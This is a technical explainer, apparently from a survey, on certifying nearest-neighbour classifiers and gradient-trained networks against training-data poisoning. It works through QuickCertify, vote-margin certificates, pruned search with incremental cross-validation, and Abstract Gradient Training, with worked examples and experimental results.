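The steps above follow the text of the paper, which takes y from the K nearest neighbours, while the printed algorithm takes it from the K + n nearest. The two versions can pick different labels, but they always give the same verdict. A label that still leads after losing n of its votes must be the most common among all K + n neighbours. It must also lead among the K nearest, because dropping the n farthest examples can't reduce its lead by more than dropping n of its own votes would.

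### Why one removal is enough

Li and colleagues give only the intuition for why QuickCertify is sound, but the full argument is short. Let c_y be the number of examples labelled y among the K + n nearest, and c_z the number with some other label z. The test requires

c_y − n > c_z for every z other than y.

Each candidate training set is formed by removing at most n examples, so at least K of the K + n examples nearest to x remain, and the new neighbours of x all come from this group. They are the original K + n minus exactly n examples, which were either removed or are not among the K nearest that remain. Label y therefore keeps at least c_y − n votes, and no other label can have more than it started with. If the inequality holds, y wins on every candidate training set. Since this is true for every K on the list, y wins whichever K cross-validation chooses.

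Removing n examples of y minimises the count of y and maximises the count of every other label, so no other removal can be worse. The same kind of dominance bound settled the nine-example majority vote at the start, except that here other examples replace the removed ones in the vote.

For a fixed K, the test is also complete, apart from ties. In the right-hand column of the table, removing the two stars leaves a real candidate training set on which triangle wins 3–2. If K can only be 5, this set shows that the prediction isn't robust. If K can take several values, it may not, because the learner might choose a different K on the smaller dataset and still predict star. QuickCertify doesn't retrain to check, so it returns "unknown" in either case.

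Working with label counts reduces the number of cases to check. Among seven neighbours, there are 7 ways to remove one example and 21 ways to remove two, for a total of 28 non-empty removal sets. If six neighbours are stars and one is a triangle, these sets reduce to four possibilities: one star, two stars, one triangle, or one of each. Li and colleagues call these label counts "removal strategies" and use them as their abstract domain. The proof then shows that only one of the four needs to be checked. For 50 neighbours with two labels and a budget of 10, about 13 billion removal sets become 65 strategies (provided each label has at least ten examples), and QuickCertify still checks only one. The check often takes less than a second even on large datasets, because it involves no cross-validation.

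### The cost of covering every K

Different values of K can each give a stable prediction and still disagree. Suppose the three nearest examples are stars, the next seven are triangles, and the budget is 1. With K = 3, the four nearest are three stars and a triangle, so star still wins 2–1 after a star is removed. With K = 9, the ten nearest are three stars and seven triangles, so triangle still wins 6–3 after a triangle is removed. Both values pass the removal test, but a poisoned example that switched the learner between them would change the prediction. QuickCertify therefore also requires the same winner for every K.

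The agreement requirement only matters if the list of candidate K values has large gaps. To pass at one K, star must lead triangle by at least n + 1 votes among the K + n nearest neighbours. To pass at the next K in the list, triangle must lead star by the same amount. Each additional neighbour changes the difference by at most one, so the two values of K must be at least 2n + 2 apart. If the list contains every whole number in a range, agreement follows from the removal tests.

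The removal test is very strict for small K. With K = 1, the verifier takes the n + 1 nearest examples and removes n of them, so y can remain the most common label only if all n + 1 have that label. Li and colleagues let K range from 1 to a tenth of the size of the training set in their experiments, so QuickCertify as described fails whenever one of the n + 1 nearest neighbours has a different label, even if cross-validation would never choose K = 1.

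### Ruling out values of K

An earlier verifier from the same group, presented in *Proving Robustness of KNN Against Adversarial Data Poisoning* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2022), does analyse the choice of K. It over-approximates cross-validation to find the values of K that the learner might choose on some candidate training set, then requires x to get the same label at each of these values.

The slides for their talk, *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2022), show how label counts bound the cross-validation error. For a held-out example that the learner misclassifies, the verifier removes neighbours with other labels to see whether the correct label could win. For one that the learner classifies correctly, it removes neighbours with the correct label to see whether that label could lose. For example, let K = 3 and n = 2, and suppose the correct label is star but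 the three nearest neighbours are one star and two triangles. If the five nearest are two stars and three triangles, removing two triangles gives star a 2–1 win, so the error might disappear. If they are one star and four triangles, triangle still wins 2–1 after the removal, so the error remains.

Counting only the errors that no removal can fix gives a lower bound on the errors for each K, and counting every error that some removal could cause or leave in place gives an upper bound. The bounds also have to allow for the attacker having inserted some of the held-out examples. The slides put the cut-off at the smallest upper bound. Suppose the bounds are 12 and 20 errors for K = 1, 4 and 10 for K = 3, and 6 and 13 for K = 5. The cut-off is then 10, so the verifier can drop K = 1, which makes more errors than K = 3 on every candidate training set. Antidote uses the same rule to drop decision-tree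 splits that can't be the best.

Ruling out a candidate value of K can make a prediction certifiable. Take the left-hand column of the table, but with 1, 3 and 5 as candidate values, and suppose the one triangle is the second-closest example to x. QuickCertify fails at K = 1, because removing the two stars among the three nearest examples leaves only the triangle. The star label passes at K = 3 and K = 5, so the 2022 verifier can certify the prediction if the error bounds rule out K = 1.

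These bounds can be loose because each held-out example gets its own worst-case removal, while a real attack has one removal set for all of them. So some values of K may stay on the list even though no candidate training set leads to them. The bounds also apply only to the division into groups that the verifier analysed. QuickCertify's guarantee covers every K that any division could produce, so it doesn't depend on which division is used.

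### Certifying from the vote margin

Before either of these methods, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, derived a certificate directly from the vote for a given K. If the winning label a has s_a votes and the runner-up b has s_b, the prediction stays the same for up to

⌈(s_a − s_b + t) / 2⌉ − 1

poisoned examples. The brackets mean rounding up, and t is 1 if a tie between the two labels goes to a and 0 if it goes to b. The reason for dividing by two is that one poisoned example can, at worst, take a vote from a and give it to b, which reduces the lead by two.

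With four stars and one triangle, the lead is 3 and the formula certifies one poisoned example. It gives the same answer for both columns of the table because it uses only the five nearest neighbours. If the attack only inserts examples, this answer is too cautious for the left-hand column. The formula must assume that a triangle replaces each star removed, whereas QuickCertify checks the next two neighbours, which are both stars.

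However, the margin certificate of Jia and colleagues also covers a broader attack, in which the attacker can modify, add or remove examples and each change counts as one. An attacker who turned two of the four stars into triangles next to x would change the vote from 4–1 for star to 3–2 for triangle, whatever the labels of the sixth and seventh neighbours. The formula therefore correctly certifies only one change under this threat model, and QuickCertify offers no protection against such an attack. A comparison that considers only inserted examples will make the margin method look weak, partly because the method protects against more kinds of change.

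The certificate also needs a fixed rule for ordering examples that are equally far from x. KNN usually chooses between them at random, so the neighbours could change even without an attack. Jia and colleagues instead rank tied examples by a cryptographic hash of their features and label, so the order of two clean examples never depends on what the attacker adds. The proof for QuickCertify also requires that removing examples doesn't change the order of the rest.

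Label flips are simpler because they don't move any examples, so the neighbours stay the same for a fixed K. Each flip can turn one vote for y into a vote for its rival, so a 4–1 lead survives one flip but not two. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) certifies predictions under up to n flipped labels in the same two stages as the 2022 verifier, first bounding the possible values of K and then checking each one. It also lets the test input vary, to verify that people who differ only in a protected attribute such as race or gender, and perhaps slightly in other features, get the same prediction.

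Changes to the features of x can change its neighbours, so the verifier needs bounds on distances as well as votes. Suppose a training example differs from x by 3 in one feature and by 0.5 in another, and each feature of x may change by up to 1. The first difference is then between 2 and 4, and the second between 0 and 1.5, so the distance is between 2 and about 4.3. Both bounds are exact because the features vary independently. The verifier uses these bounds to compile a list that includes every possible neighbour, omitting an example only if at least K others are certain to be closer.

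### Certifying several inputs together

An attacker who could change either of two predictions might not be able to change both. Jia and colleagues use this to certify groups of test inputs jointly, but only for a related learner that takes a vote among all training examples within a fixed distance r of x. With KNN, a new neighbour pushes out an old one, which makes it difficult to bound the effects on several inputs together.

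Suppose two test inputs have different predicted labels, each predicted label leads the runner-up by five votes, and the attacker can modify three examples. In the worst case, all three modified examples end up near both inputs and vote for both runners-up, which reduces each lead to two. The modifications also remove three old votes. Since the predicted labels differ, each lost vote can reduce only one of the leads. The attacker would need to remove four votes to bring both leads to zero, so at least one prediction stays the same. Neither input could be certified separately, because all three lost votes could count against its remaining lead of two.

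On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples, Jia and colleagues report that joint certification increased certified accuracy by 15.1%. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test inputs that the learner classifies correctly under any attack within the budget. A better measure of similarity can help more. On CIFAR10, a set of colour photographs, with 500 poisoned examples, KNN's certified accuracy rose by 43.0% when the features came from CLIP, an image model already trained on other data. The certificate covers only the examples that vote, so it assumes that nobody poisoned CLIP's training data.

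### Is it sound to fix K?

Li and colleagues call this certificate unsound, which is a stronger objection than they make elsewhere. In their 2022 slides, they say that the earlier method verifies only part of the problem, and in their fairness paper, they say that it considers the prediction step but ignores the learning step.

The margin certificate holds only for a fixed K, so it can mislead a user who tunes K on the training data. In the example with three stars followed by seven triangles, the certificate tolerates one poisoned example both at K = 3, where star wins 3–0, and at K = 9, where triangle wins 6–3. If one poisoned example caused the learner to choose K = 3 instead of 9, the prediction would change from triangle to star, and a user who thought the certificate also covered the choice of K would wrongly conclude that the prediction was safe.

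Jia and colleagues' theorem takes K as given, so tuning K on data the attacker could have poisoned would be the user's mistake. The guarantee holds in practice if the user sets K before collecting the data, or tunes it on separate data that the attacker couldn't alter.

Users who tune K on data that may be poisoned can also calculate the margin certificate for every candidate K and accept the prediction only if all of them give the same label and tolerate n poisoned examples. This covers the tuning step and keeps the protection against modified and deleted examples, as long as the list of candidates doesn't depend on the data. However, the strictness at small K that limits QuickCertify is worse here. At K = 1 the lead is a single vote, which the formula never certifies against even one poisoned example, so users would have to remove the smallest values from the list before looking at the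 data.

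## Nearest neighbours: narrowing the search and finding violations

When QuickCertify returns "unknown", the prediction may be fragile, or the check may have been too strict. The rest of the 2023 verifier by Li and colleagues finds out which by testing real candidate training sets. It works like the enumeration loop, except that it first discards the candidates that cannot change the prediction, and it finds K for each remaining candidate by updating stored results instead of tuning from scratch. If the verifier tests every remaining candidate without finding a violation (a candidate that changes the prediction), it still proves robustness, provided that it has discarded only harmless candidates.

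### The fewest neighbours that have to go

The verifier decides which candidates to discard using what Li and colleagues call the minimal violating removal. For a given K, this is the smallest number m of examples near x whose removal could stop y from winning the vote. To test whether i removals are enough, the verifier takes the K + i nearest neighbours, removes i examples labelled y and checks whether y still leads among the remaining K. This is the quick check with i in place of n, and removing examples labelled y is again the worst case. If m is greater than n at every K, no candidate can change the prediction, so the verifier doesn't need to search.

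In the earlier example with K = 5, the five nearest neighbours are four stars and one triangle, and the next two points are triangles. Removing one star leaves a 3–2 majority for star, but removing two gives triangle a 3–2 majority, so m = 2.

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) considers an attacker who can replace examples instead of only inserting them. It proves that, for a fixed K, the number of replacements needed to change a correct prediction is half the vote margin, rounded up. For a 4–1 vote this is 2, one more than the margin certificate of Jia and colleagues tolerates.

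Neither number settles the question when the learner tunes K on the same data, so the verifier still has to search.

### Finding the number by binary search

The verifier could find m by trying i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Binary search is faster, but it works only if every number of removals from m upwards can also change the winner. Li and colleagues prove this monotonicity. Suppose that removing some set S of i examples from the K + i nearest neighbours leaves K examples among which y does not win. For any larger number j, removing S and the j − i neighbours ranked from K + i + 1 to K + j leaves the same K examples, so y still does not win. So if i removals are too few, any smaller number is also too few.

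Their example has K = 2 and a budget of n = 5. The nearest neighbours are, in order, two stars, two triangles and a star, and the prediction is star. The search starts with the range 0 to 6, where 6 means that five removals are not enough.

- It first tries 3. Removing three stars from the five nearest leaves two triangles, so the label changes and the range shrinks to 0–3.
- It then tries 1. Removing one star from the three nearest leaves a star and a triangle. Li and colleagues count this tie as a change, so the range becomes 0–1.
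- It finally tries 0. The two nearest are both stars, so nothing changes and the answer is 1.

If the learner broke ties in favour of star, the correct answer would be 2, because only triangles would remain of the four nearest neighbours once two stars were removed. Counting the tie as a change is the safe choice because overestimating m could make the verifier discard a candidate that changes the prediction, while underestimating it makes the verifier test some harmless candidates.

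For a budget of 180, binary search needs 8 checks, while trying each value in turn could take 180. Each check only counts labels, so the saving is small for a single K. But the MNIST experiments have 6,000 possible values of K, so binary search reduces the work for each test input from about a million checks to 48,000.

### How many candidates are left

For each K, the verifier keeps only the removal sets that contain at least m of the K + n examples nearest to x. This discards no set that could make y lose the vote. If a set removes r examples that were closer to x than the farthest of the K nearest examples that remain, the new neighbours are the original K + r nearest examples minus those r. By the definition of m, y can lose the vote only if r is at least m. All r of these examples are among the K + n nearest, because r cannot exceed n.

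Counting the remaining sets is straightforward. A removal set takes i examples from the K + n nearest, where i lies between m and n, and up to n − i from the rest of the data:

number of sets = Σᵢ₌ₘⁿ C(K + n, i) · [C(|T| − K − n, 0) + … + C(|T| − K − n, n − i)].

The Iris training set in the experiments has 135 examples. If the budget is 3 and K can only be 5, the neighbourhood contains 8 examples and the other 127 are outside it. If m = 2, the verifier can choose two examples from the neighbourhood in 28 ways and combine each pair with nothing or with one of the 127 others, which gives 28 × 128 = 3,584 sets. It can also choose three from the neighbourhood in 56 ways, for a total of 3,640 sets.

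| Minimal violating removal | Candidates to test | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 410,176 | 100% |
| 1 | 68,672 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 3,640 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 56 | 0.01% |
| 4 (more than n) | 0 | 0% |

Even m = 1 eliminates five out of six candidates, because most removal sets contain none of the eight nearest examples. Each further increase in m cuts the number of remaining candidates much more sharply. The pruning therefore works best on predictions that only just fail the quick check.

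The reduction counts the neighbours in a removal set but ignores their labels. Suppose m = 3 and the eight nearest examples are five stars and three triangles. Star can lose its lead only if all three removed examples are stars, as in 10 of the 56 possible sets. The printed algorithm tests all 56, but the verifier could skip the other 46 after recounting the votes, without tuning K again.

### Several values of K

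When K can take more than one value, the learner's choice for a given candidate is not known in advance. The verifier can discard a candidate only if it is ruled out for every K, so the search has to cover the union of the reduced sets.

If a few removals can change the label at even one value of K, most of the pruning can be lost. Suppose the learner can choose between K = 1 and K = 5, with the same 135 examples and budget of 3. The eight nearest examples are, in order, a star, a triangle, four stars and two triangles. At K = 5, changing the label takes three removals, which leaves 56 candidates. At K = 1, removing the nearest star changes the label, and the reduced set has 35,384 candidates. The union of the two sets has 35,388.

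If m = 0 for any K, nothing is pruned. This happens when the K nearest neighbours favour a label other than y before any removal. In the earlier example of three stars followed by seven triangles, a learner that uses K = 3 predicts star, but with K = 9 it would predict triangle on the full data. Removing an example anywhere in the training set could change the prediction by making the learner switch to K = 9, so the search must consider every candidate.

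Li and colleagues say that this case is rare and never occurred in their experiments. That is surprising given how many values of K they allow. On MNIST, its absence would mean that every test image's nearest training image has the same label as the most common one among its nearest 6,000, which is about the number of training images of each digit. Their tool may first drop the values of K that cross-validation could never choose, as their 2022 verifier does. This would fit their introduction, which describes the reduction as an analysis of both the learning and prediction phases, although the printed algorithm covers only prediction.

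### Updating the cross-validation

Each remaining candidate still needs its own K. Tuning from scratch means predicting the label of every training example at every possible K. For MNIST, that is 60,000 predictions for each of 6,000 values of K. But a candidate differs from T by at most n examples, so most of these predictions are the same as for T.

When the verifier tunes K on the full training set, it stores two things: the division into groups, and an error set for each group and each K, which lists the examples in the group that the learner misclassifies. For each candidate, it then corrects the error sets in three ways:

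- If a misclassified example is in the removal set, it leaves the error set, because it is no longer in the data.
- If an example was misclassified but its new neighbours give it the correct label, it also leaves the error set.
- If an example was classified correctly but its new neighbours give it a wrong label, it enters the error set.

Suppose one group has 14 examples and the learner misclassifies two of them, a and b, at K = 5. A candidate removes a and two examples from other groups. One of those two was a neighbour of b with the wrong label, and the neighbour that replaces it changes the vote to the correct label. The other voted for the correct label of c, another example in the first group, which the learner now misclassifies. The group's new error set contains only c, and the group now has 13 examples, so its error rate falls from 2/14 to 1/13. The verifier averages the new rates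 over the groups for each K and chooses the K with the lowest average.

The first correction requires only looking up the removed examples. For the other two, the verifier has to find the examples whose predictions could have changed, which Li and colleagues call the influenced set. An example belongs to it if it meets three conditions:

1. It is not in the removal set.
2. At least one of its nearest neighbours is in the removal set, counting as many neighbours as the largest possible K.
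3. QuickCertify fails for it, using the other groups as the training data.

If the second condition fails, the example has the same neighbours as before at every K. If the third fails, no removal of up to n examples can change its label at any K. In both cases the stored result is still correct, so the update gives the same answer as a full recalculation on the same groups.

The second condition excludes most examples when the removal set is small. Each example's list of neighbours is as long as the largest K, which is a tenth of the training set in these experiments. A removed example therefore appears, on average, in the lists of a tenth of the others, so the condition excludes about 90% of examples for a budget of 1. When a candidate removes 180 examples, much of the dataset may have a removed example in its lists, and the third condition matters more. The verifier could compute the third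 condition once and reuse it for the whole search, because it does not depend on which examples the candidate removes.

The update also keeps every remaining example in its original group. Real cross-validation might divide the smaller dataset differently and choose another K. A certificate from the search therefore covers only the division that the verifier used, whereas one from QuickCertify holds for every division. A "falsified" result has the same restriction, so anyone confirming the evidence by retraining should use the same groups.

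### What enumeration costs in practice

Li and colleagues compared their verifier with plain enumeration on two small datasets: Iris, with 135 training examples and 15 test inputs, and Digits, with 1,617 training examples and 180 test inputs. They used ten-fold cross-validation and one processor thread. They stopped enumeration after 7,200 seconds per test input and the other methods after 1,800 seconds.

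| Dataset and budget | Candidates | Enumeration: average time | Enumeration: inputs decided | 2023 verifier: average time | 2023 verifier: inputs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, n = 1 | 136 | 49 s | 15 of 15 | 1 s | 15 of 15 |
| Iris, n = 2 | 9,181 | 3,086 s | 15 of 15 | 5 s | 15 of 15 |
| Iris, n = 3 | 410,176 | 6,721 s | 1 of 15 | 120 s | 14 of 15 |
| Digits, n = 1 | 1,618 | 7,168 s | 1 of 180 | 3 s | 180 of 180 |

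On Iris with a budget of 2, the 2023 verifier is about 600 times faster than enumeration, and both certify 14 inputs and falsify one. Enumeration takes about a third of a second per candidate, so with a budget of 3 it would need about 38 hours to certify one input.

Digits has far fewer candidates at n = 1, but each takes longer to check because there are more examples to classify during tuning. In a separate measurement for their 2022 talk, Li and colleagues report that enumeration took 8,032 seconds per input. That exceeded the 7,200-second limit by only about 14 minutes, but raising the budget to n = 2 would multiply the number of candidates by roughly 800.

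The average of 120 seconds for Iris with n = 3 is misleading. One of the 15 inputs remained "unknown", so it must have used the full 1,800 seconds, which alone gives an average of 120 seconds across the 15 inputs. The other 14 took almost no time.

On these small datasets, the search also certifies inputs that the 2022 verifier misses. For budgets of n = 1, 2 and 3, the 2022 verifier certified 14, 13 and 11 of the Iris inputs, and the search certified 15, 14 and 13. (The text of the 2023 paper gives 11 for the 2022 verifier at n = 2, but its results table gives 13.) On Digits with n = 1, the number of certified inputs rose from 172 to 179, and the search falsified the one remaining input.

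### Results with larger budgets

The main experiment adds four larger datasets. HAR contains smartphone sensor readings of six human activities (9,784 training examples), Letter contains the 26 letters of the alphabet (18,999), and MNIST and CIFAR10 have 60,000 and 50,000 training images. The column for the 2022 verifier shows 100% minus the share of inputs it left "unknown", because that verifier cannot falsify robustness.

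| Dataset | Budget | Certified, 2022 verifier | Certified, 2023 verifier | Falsified, 2023 | Unknown, 2023 | Average time, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 73.3% | 86.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 120 s |
| Digits | 16 | 80.6% | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 19 s |
| HAR | 97 | 71.7% | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% | 21 s |
| Letter | 190 | 5.5% | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 4 s |
| MNIST | 180 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 47 s |
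| CIFAR10 | 150 | 36.0% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 558 s |

The 2023 verifier leaves very few inputs undecided, but some of the percentages are slightly off. The HAR figures add up to 99.4%, and the small drop in certificates for Digits is about one test input, so it may be a rounding error.

The share of certified inputs rises noticeably only on Iris, where two flowers account for the 13.3-point increase. On the four larger datasets, the search turned nearly all the unknowns into falsifications and added almost no certificates, mainly because almost no robust predictions were left to certify. For every CIFAR10 input that the 2022 verifier had failed to certify, the search found a removal set that changes the prediction, so its 36.0% was already the highest rate that any sound verifier could reach at this budget. Without the search, there was no way to know that the 2022 verifier's over-approximation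 lost no certificates on CIFAR10 and at most two percentage points on MNIST.

Where robust predictions do remain, the search is unlikely to certify them at these budgets. It can stop as soon as it finds one violation, but to certify a prediction it must test every remaining candidate. Even in the best case, where m equals n, there are C(K + n, n) candidates for each K. For K = 5, that is 56 candidates when n = 3 and 1.7 billion when n = 180, which is far too many to test within a limit of 1,800 seconds. On MNIST at this budget, the quick check produced all of the certificates.

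This may also explain an odd result on MNIST. With a budget of 1, the verifier leaves 10% of the inputs undecided, but with a budget of 180 it leaves only 2%. Many of the undecided inputs at the small budget are probably robust, and proving it would mean testing thousands of candidates. If the search has to test all 6,001 nearest examples, it has about 0.3 seconds for each, and each test has to update the cross-validation for 6,000 values of K. At the larger budget, many of the same predictions are no longer robust, and finding one violation settles each one.

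When m is well below n, the number of remaining candidates is very large, so finding a violation quickly depends on where the search starts. The printed algorithm does not specify the order in which to try them. The tool falsified 64% of the CIFAR10 inputs within the time limit, so it presumably starts with removal sets that contain many examples near x that are labelled y.

The certified share for CIFAR10 also suggests that the tool drops some values of K. The experiments allow K = 1, where the quick check passes only if all n + 1 nearest examples have the same label. With a budget of 150, the 151 nearest training images would all need to have the same label for 36% of the test images, which is implausible for a dataset in which 64% of predictions are not robust. The 36% figure and its exact agreement with the 2022 verifier are much easier to explain if the tool first rules out the small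 values of K.

### Reading the rates

A budget's effect on the vote depends on its size relative to the number of training examples near x, rather than to the size of the whole training set. Letter has about 730 training examples per class, so a budget of 190, or 1% of the data, equals about a quarter of a class. For MNIST, a budget of 180 equals about 3% of a class. This helps explain why 94.4% of the Letter predictions are fragile and only 23.0% of the MNIST ones. It does not explain the CIFAR10 result, where the budget is also 3% of a class. The likely cause there is that photographs of different objects are often a small Euclidean distance apart, so many votes are close even before any poisoning.

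In these experiments, Li and colleagues chose a number of examples up to the budget, copied that many training examples at random, altered the copies and their labels, and added them to the training set. The verdicts are valid wherever the poison came from, because they cover every possible removal set. But an attacker who placed examples close to x would have made the vote tighter, which would probably have lowered the share of certified predictions.

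In the same comparison, the margin certificate of Jia and colleagues certified 61.9% of inputs on MNIST, 10.0% on CIFAR10, and none on the other four datasets. These poor results follow largely from its formula, which can certify n poisoned examples only if the winning label leads by at least 2n votes. K must therefore be at least 2n, which is 194 for HAR and 380 for Letter. With a smaller K, the certificate fails for every input, even if the vote is unanimous. Unlike either verifier by Li and colleagues, it also covers modified and deleted examples.

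The 2022 verifier is the better choice on the large datasets for someone who only needs to know which predictions are safe to use. It takes about a second per input and certifies almost as many predictions as the 2023 verifier, which, at 558 seconds per image, would take about 65 days on a single thread to check the 10,000 test images of CIFAR10. The 2023 verifier's extra verdicts help a trainer decide what to do about predictions that aren't certified. It may be reasonable to try a more precise verifier on an "unknown" prediction, but no sound verifier can certify a "falsified" one at that budget, so the trainer would have to collect better data, justify a smaller budget or change the learner.

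### Searching for removals and searching for attacks

An attacker who starts from clean data must instead decide what to insert. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023), in *Training-Time Attacks against K-nearest Neighbors*, prove that finding the best insertion is NP-hard even when K = 1 and the attacker can add only one example. Attacking a single test input would be easy, since the attacker could place an example with the wrong label right next to it. The difficulty presumably comes from choosing one position that influences many predictions at once.

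With removals, a budget of 1 leaves only |T| + 1 candidates, and the verifier can test them one by one. The problem becomes hard only because larger budgets allow more combinations. Because the list is finite, the verifier's search is complete once it has tested every candidate, while an attack algorithm has no such endpoint. Vartanian and colleagues offer a greedy method and another that can return its best attack so far whenever the user stops it. Either can show that a model is vulnerable.

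Li and colleagues expect their approach to carry over to other classifiers based on distances or majority votes, and to other systems that use cross-validation. Label flips are another natural extension. The fairness verifier by Li and colleagues already uses over-approximation to certify KNN predictions when some training labels are wrong. A search over flips could use a smaller neighbourhood than one over removals, since only the labels of the K nearest examples can affect the vote. With two classes, 135 examples, a budget of 3 and K = 5, overturning a 4–1 vote takes at least two flips among the five nearest labels. Only 1,320 of the 410,176 possible labellings meet that condition, compared with the 3,640 candidates that remain for removals when m = 2.

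## Gradient-trained networks: bounding the parameters step by step

The verifiers for trees and nearest neighbours can cover huge numbers of candidate training sets because those learners rely heavily on counting labels. A neural network's output, however, depends on the exact value of every feature it was trained on. If an attacker can change these features continuously, there are infinitely many candidates, and a verifier cannot sort them by label counts. It can instead track the network's parameters during training and bound how far the attacker could have moved each one.

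### Training in small steps

A network computes its output from the input and a long list of numbers, its parameters θ, which training adjusts in many small steps. The loss measures how wrong the network is on an example. The gradient of the loss contains one number per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. At each step, gradient descent takes a batch of b examples, averages their gradients and moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

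θ ← θ − α · (g₁ + … + g_b) / b.

Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step.

A poisoned example contributes a wrong gradient whenever it appears in a batch. It also changes all later gradients, including those of clean examples, by shifting the parameters θ at which the learner computes them.

### An interval for every parameter

Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), which Sosnin and colleagues first presented in a preliminary form in 2024, replaces each parameter with an interval [θᴸ, θᵁ]. The interval contains the parameter's value under every candidate training set:

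1. Set both ends of every interval to the parameter's initial value.
2. For each example in the batch, bound its gradient over all parameter values in the intervals, both for the example as given and for any version the attacker could have produced.
3. Combine these into a lower bound Δᴸ and an upper bound Δᵁ on the average gradient.
4. Replace θᴸ with θᴸ − αΔᵁ, and θᵁ with θᵁ − αΔᴸ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next batch.

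Step 4 uses the upper gradient bound to compute the lower parameter bound, and vice versa, because the largest gradient moves the parameter down the most. The proof of soundness is by induction. The intervals contain the true parameters at the start, and if they contain them before a step, they also contain them after it. The proof assumes that the initial values and the order of the examples are fixed.

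To certify a test input, AGT passes it through the network with intervals in place of parameters. This gives an interval for each class's score, and AGT certifies the prediction if the lowest possible score of one class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. Antidote makes the same comparison between class shares at the end of a tree's path, but it repeats its whole analysis for each test input. AGT trains once and uses the same parameter intervals for every input.

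AGT can also bound a network's accuracy on a whole test set by counting the inputs that it certifies as correct. This count may underestimate the network's accuracy under attack, because it assumes the worst-case parameters for each input separately, while a real attack produces a single network. For backdoor attacks, AGT also lets the test input vary within the limits of the trigger. Sosnin and colleagues also use the intervals for problems with no attacker, such as bounding how much a model would change if people asked for their data to be removed.

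### Bounding one example's gradient

Suppose a network has a single weight w, predicts w·x, and is trained with squared error, so the gradient is 2(wx − y)x. Earlier steps have left w somewhere in [0.9, 1.1], and the next example has x = 2 and y = 1. AGT first works forwards and computes that the prediction is in [1.8, 2.2]. It then works backwards and computes that twice the error is in [1.6, 2.4], which it multiplies by x to put the gradient in [3.2, 4.8].

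If the attacker may also have changed x by up to 0.1, then x is in [1.9, 2.1], the prediction is in [1.71, 2.31], and the gradient is in [2.70, 5.50]. Uncertainty about x enters both the forward and backward passes, whereas uncertainty about y enters only the backward pass. In regression, poisoned features therefore loosen the bounds more than poisoned labels do, if both can change by the same amount.

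In classification, flipping labels usually does more damage than altering features, because a flip changes a label from 0 to 1 while features typically change by only a small ε. In a test on two interlocking half-moons of points, allowing 5 flipped labels gave bounds about as wide as allowing 200 examples with slightly altered features.

AGT is even weaker when there are more than two classes. The backward calculation starts from p − y for each class, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. After a label flip, exactly one class still has y = 1. But AGT's general bound for label flips lets y be 0 or 1 for each class separately, so with ten classes it also covers an impossible label that marks all ten as correct.

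Interval bounds tend to loosen exponentially with network depth. AGT partly counters this with an extension of CROWN, an existing method for bounding a network's outputs. CROWN encloses each neuron's response between two straight lines, which preserves some of the relationships between neurons that separate intervals lose. It requires the sign of each line's coefficient, so AGT uses a constant bound where the parameter intervals don't determine the sign. CROWN tends to give tighter results for deeper networks, but plain intervals can be better for shallow, wide ones, so AGT computes both and keeps the tighter bound for each value. AGT uses only plain intervals for the backward calculation, because straight-line bounds on the gradient of the loss were often much looser.

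Computing plain intervals takes at most four times as long as an ordinary forward and backward pass, while CROWN's running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width.

### Bounding the update

Suppose the attacker can change up to n examples in a batch, each by a limited amount. For one parameter, let uᵢ be the upper bound on the gradient of example i as given, and ũᵢ the upper bound if the attacker may have altered it. The most that tampering with example i can add is ũᵢ − uᵢ, so AGT adds the n largest of these differences:

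Δᵁ = (1/b) · [u₁ + … + u_b + the sum of the n largest values of ũᵢ − uᵢ].

The lower bound has the same form, with the signs reversed.

For example, suppose the gradients of five examples for one parameter are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.0, with a mean of 0.1. For simplicity, assume this is the first step, so the parameters are known exactly. If tampering could move these gradients by at most 0.05, 0.02, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.04 in either direction, an attacker with a budget of one could shift the mean most by changing the third example, which would leave the mean between 0.08 and 0.12.

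If the attacker can replace examples with arbitrary new ones, their gradients may be arbitrarily large and no finite bound exists. The learner therefore has to clip the gradients, which means cutting off every component at −κ and κ. To find the upper bound, AGT drops the n smallest gradients and adds κ for each replacement:

Δᵁ = (1/b) · [the sum of the b − n largest uᵢ + nκ].

For the lower bound, it drops the n largest gradients (using their lower bounds) and subtracts nκ.

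With the same five gradients, κ = 1 and one replacement, the highest mean comes from replacing −0.1 with 1, which gives (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.0 + 1) / 5 = 0.32. The lowest comes from replacing 0.3 with −1, which gives (0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.0 − 1) / 5 = −0.16. The interval [−0.16, 0.32] includes zero, so one replaced example could reverse the direction in which the parameter moves. If the parameter is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the clean step takes it to 0.49, and AGT records the interval [0.468, 0.516].

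### Different examples for different parameters

For a single parameter at the first step, these bounds are exact, provided that some example really has a gradient of 1 or −1. They lose precision because AGT applies the formula to each parameter separately. Suppose the five examples have gradients of −0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.0 and 0.1 for a second parameter. Its mean is highest when the attacker replaces the first example, while the first parameter's mean is highest when the attacker replaces the third:

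| | Highest mean, first parameter | Highest mean, second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker replaces the first example | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Attacker replaces the third example | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| AGT's bound | 0.32 | 0.28 |

No single replacement can produce both values in the last row. When a network has thousands of parameters, AGT may in effect allow the attacker to replace a different example for each parameter.

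The inserted example is also unrealistic because it would need the largest possible gradient for every parameter at once. In many networks, hidden neurons output only zero or positive numbers. A weight's gradient is its input multiplied by an error signal shared by all the weights into the same neuron. When those inputs come from such hidden neurons, a single example cannot give two of these weights gradients of opposite sign, yet AGT's intervals allow for inserted examples that push one of them up and another down.

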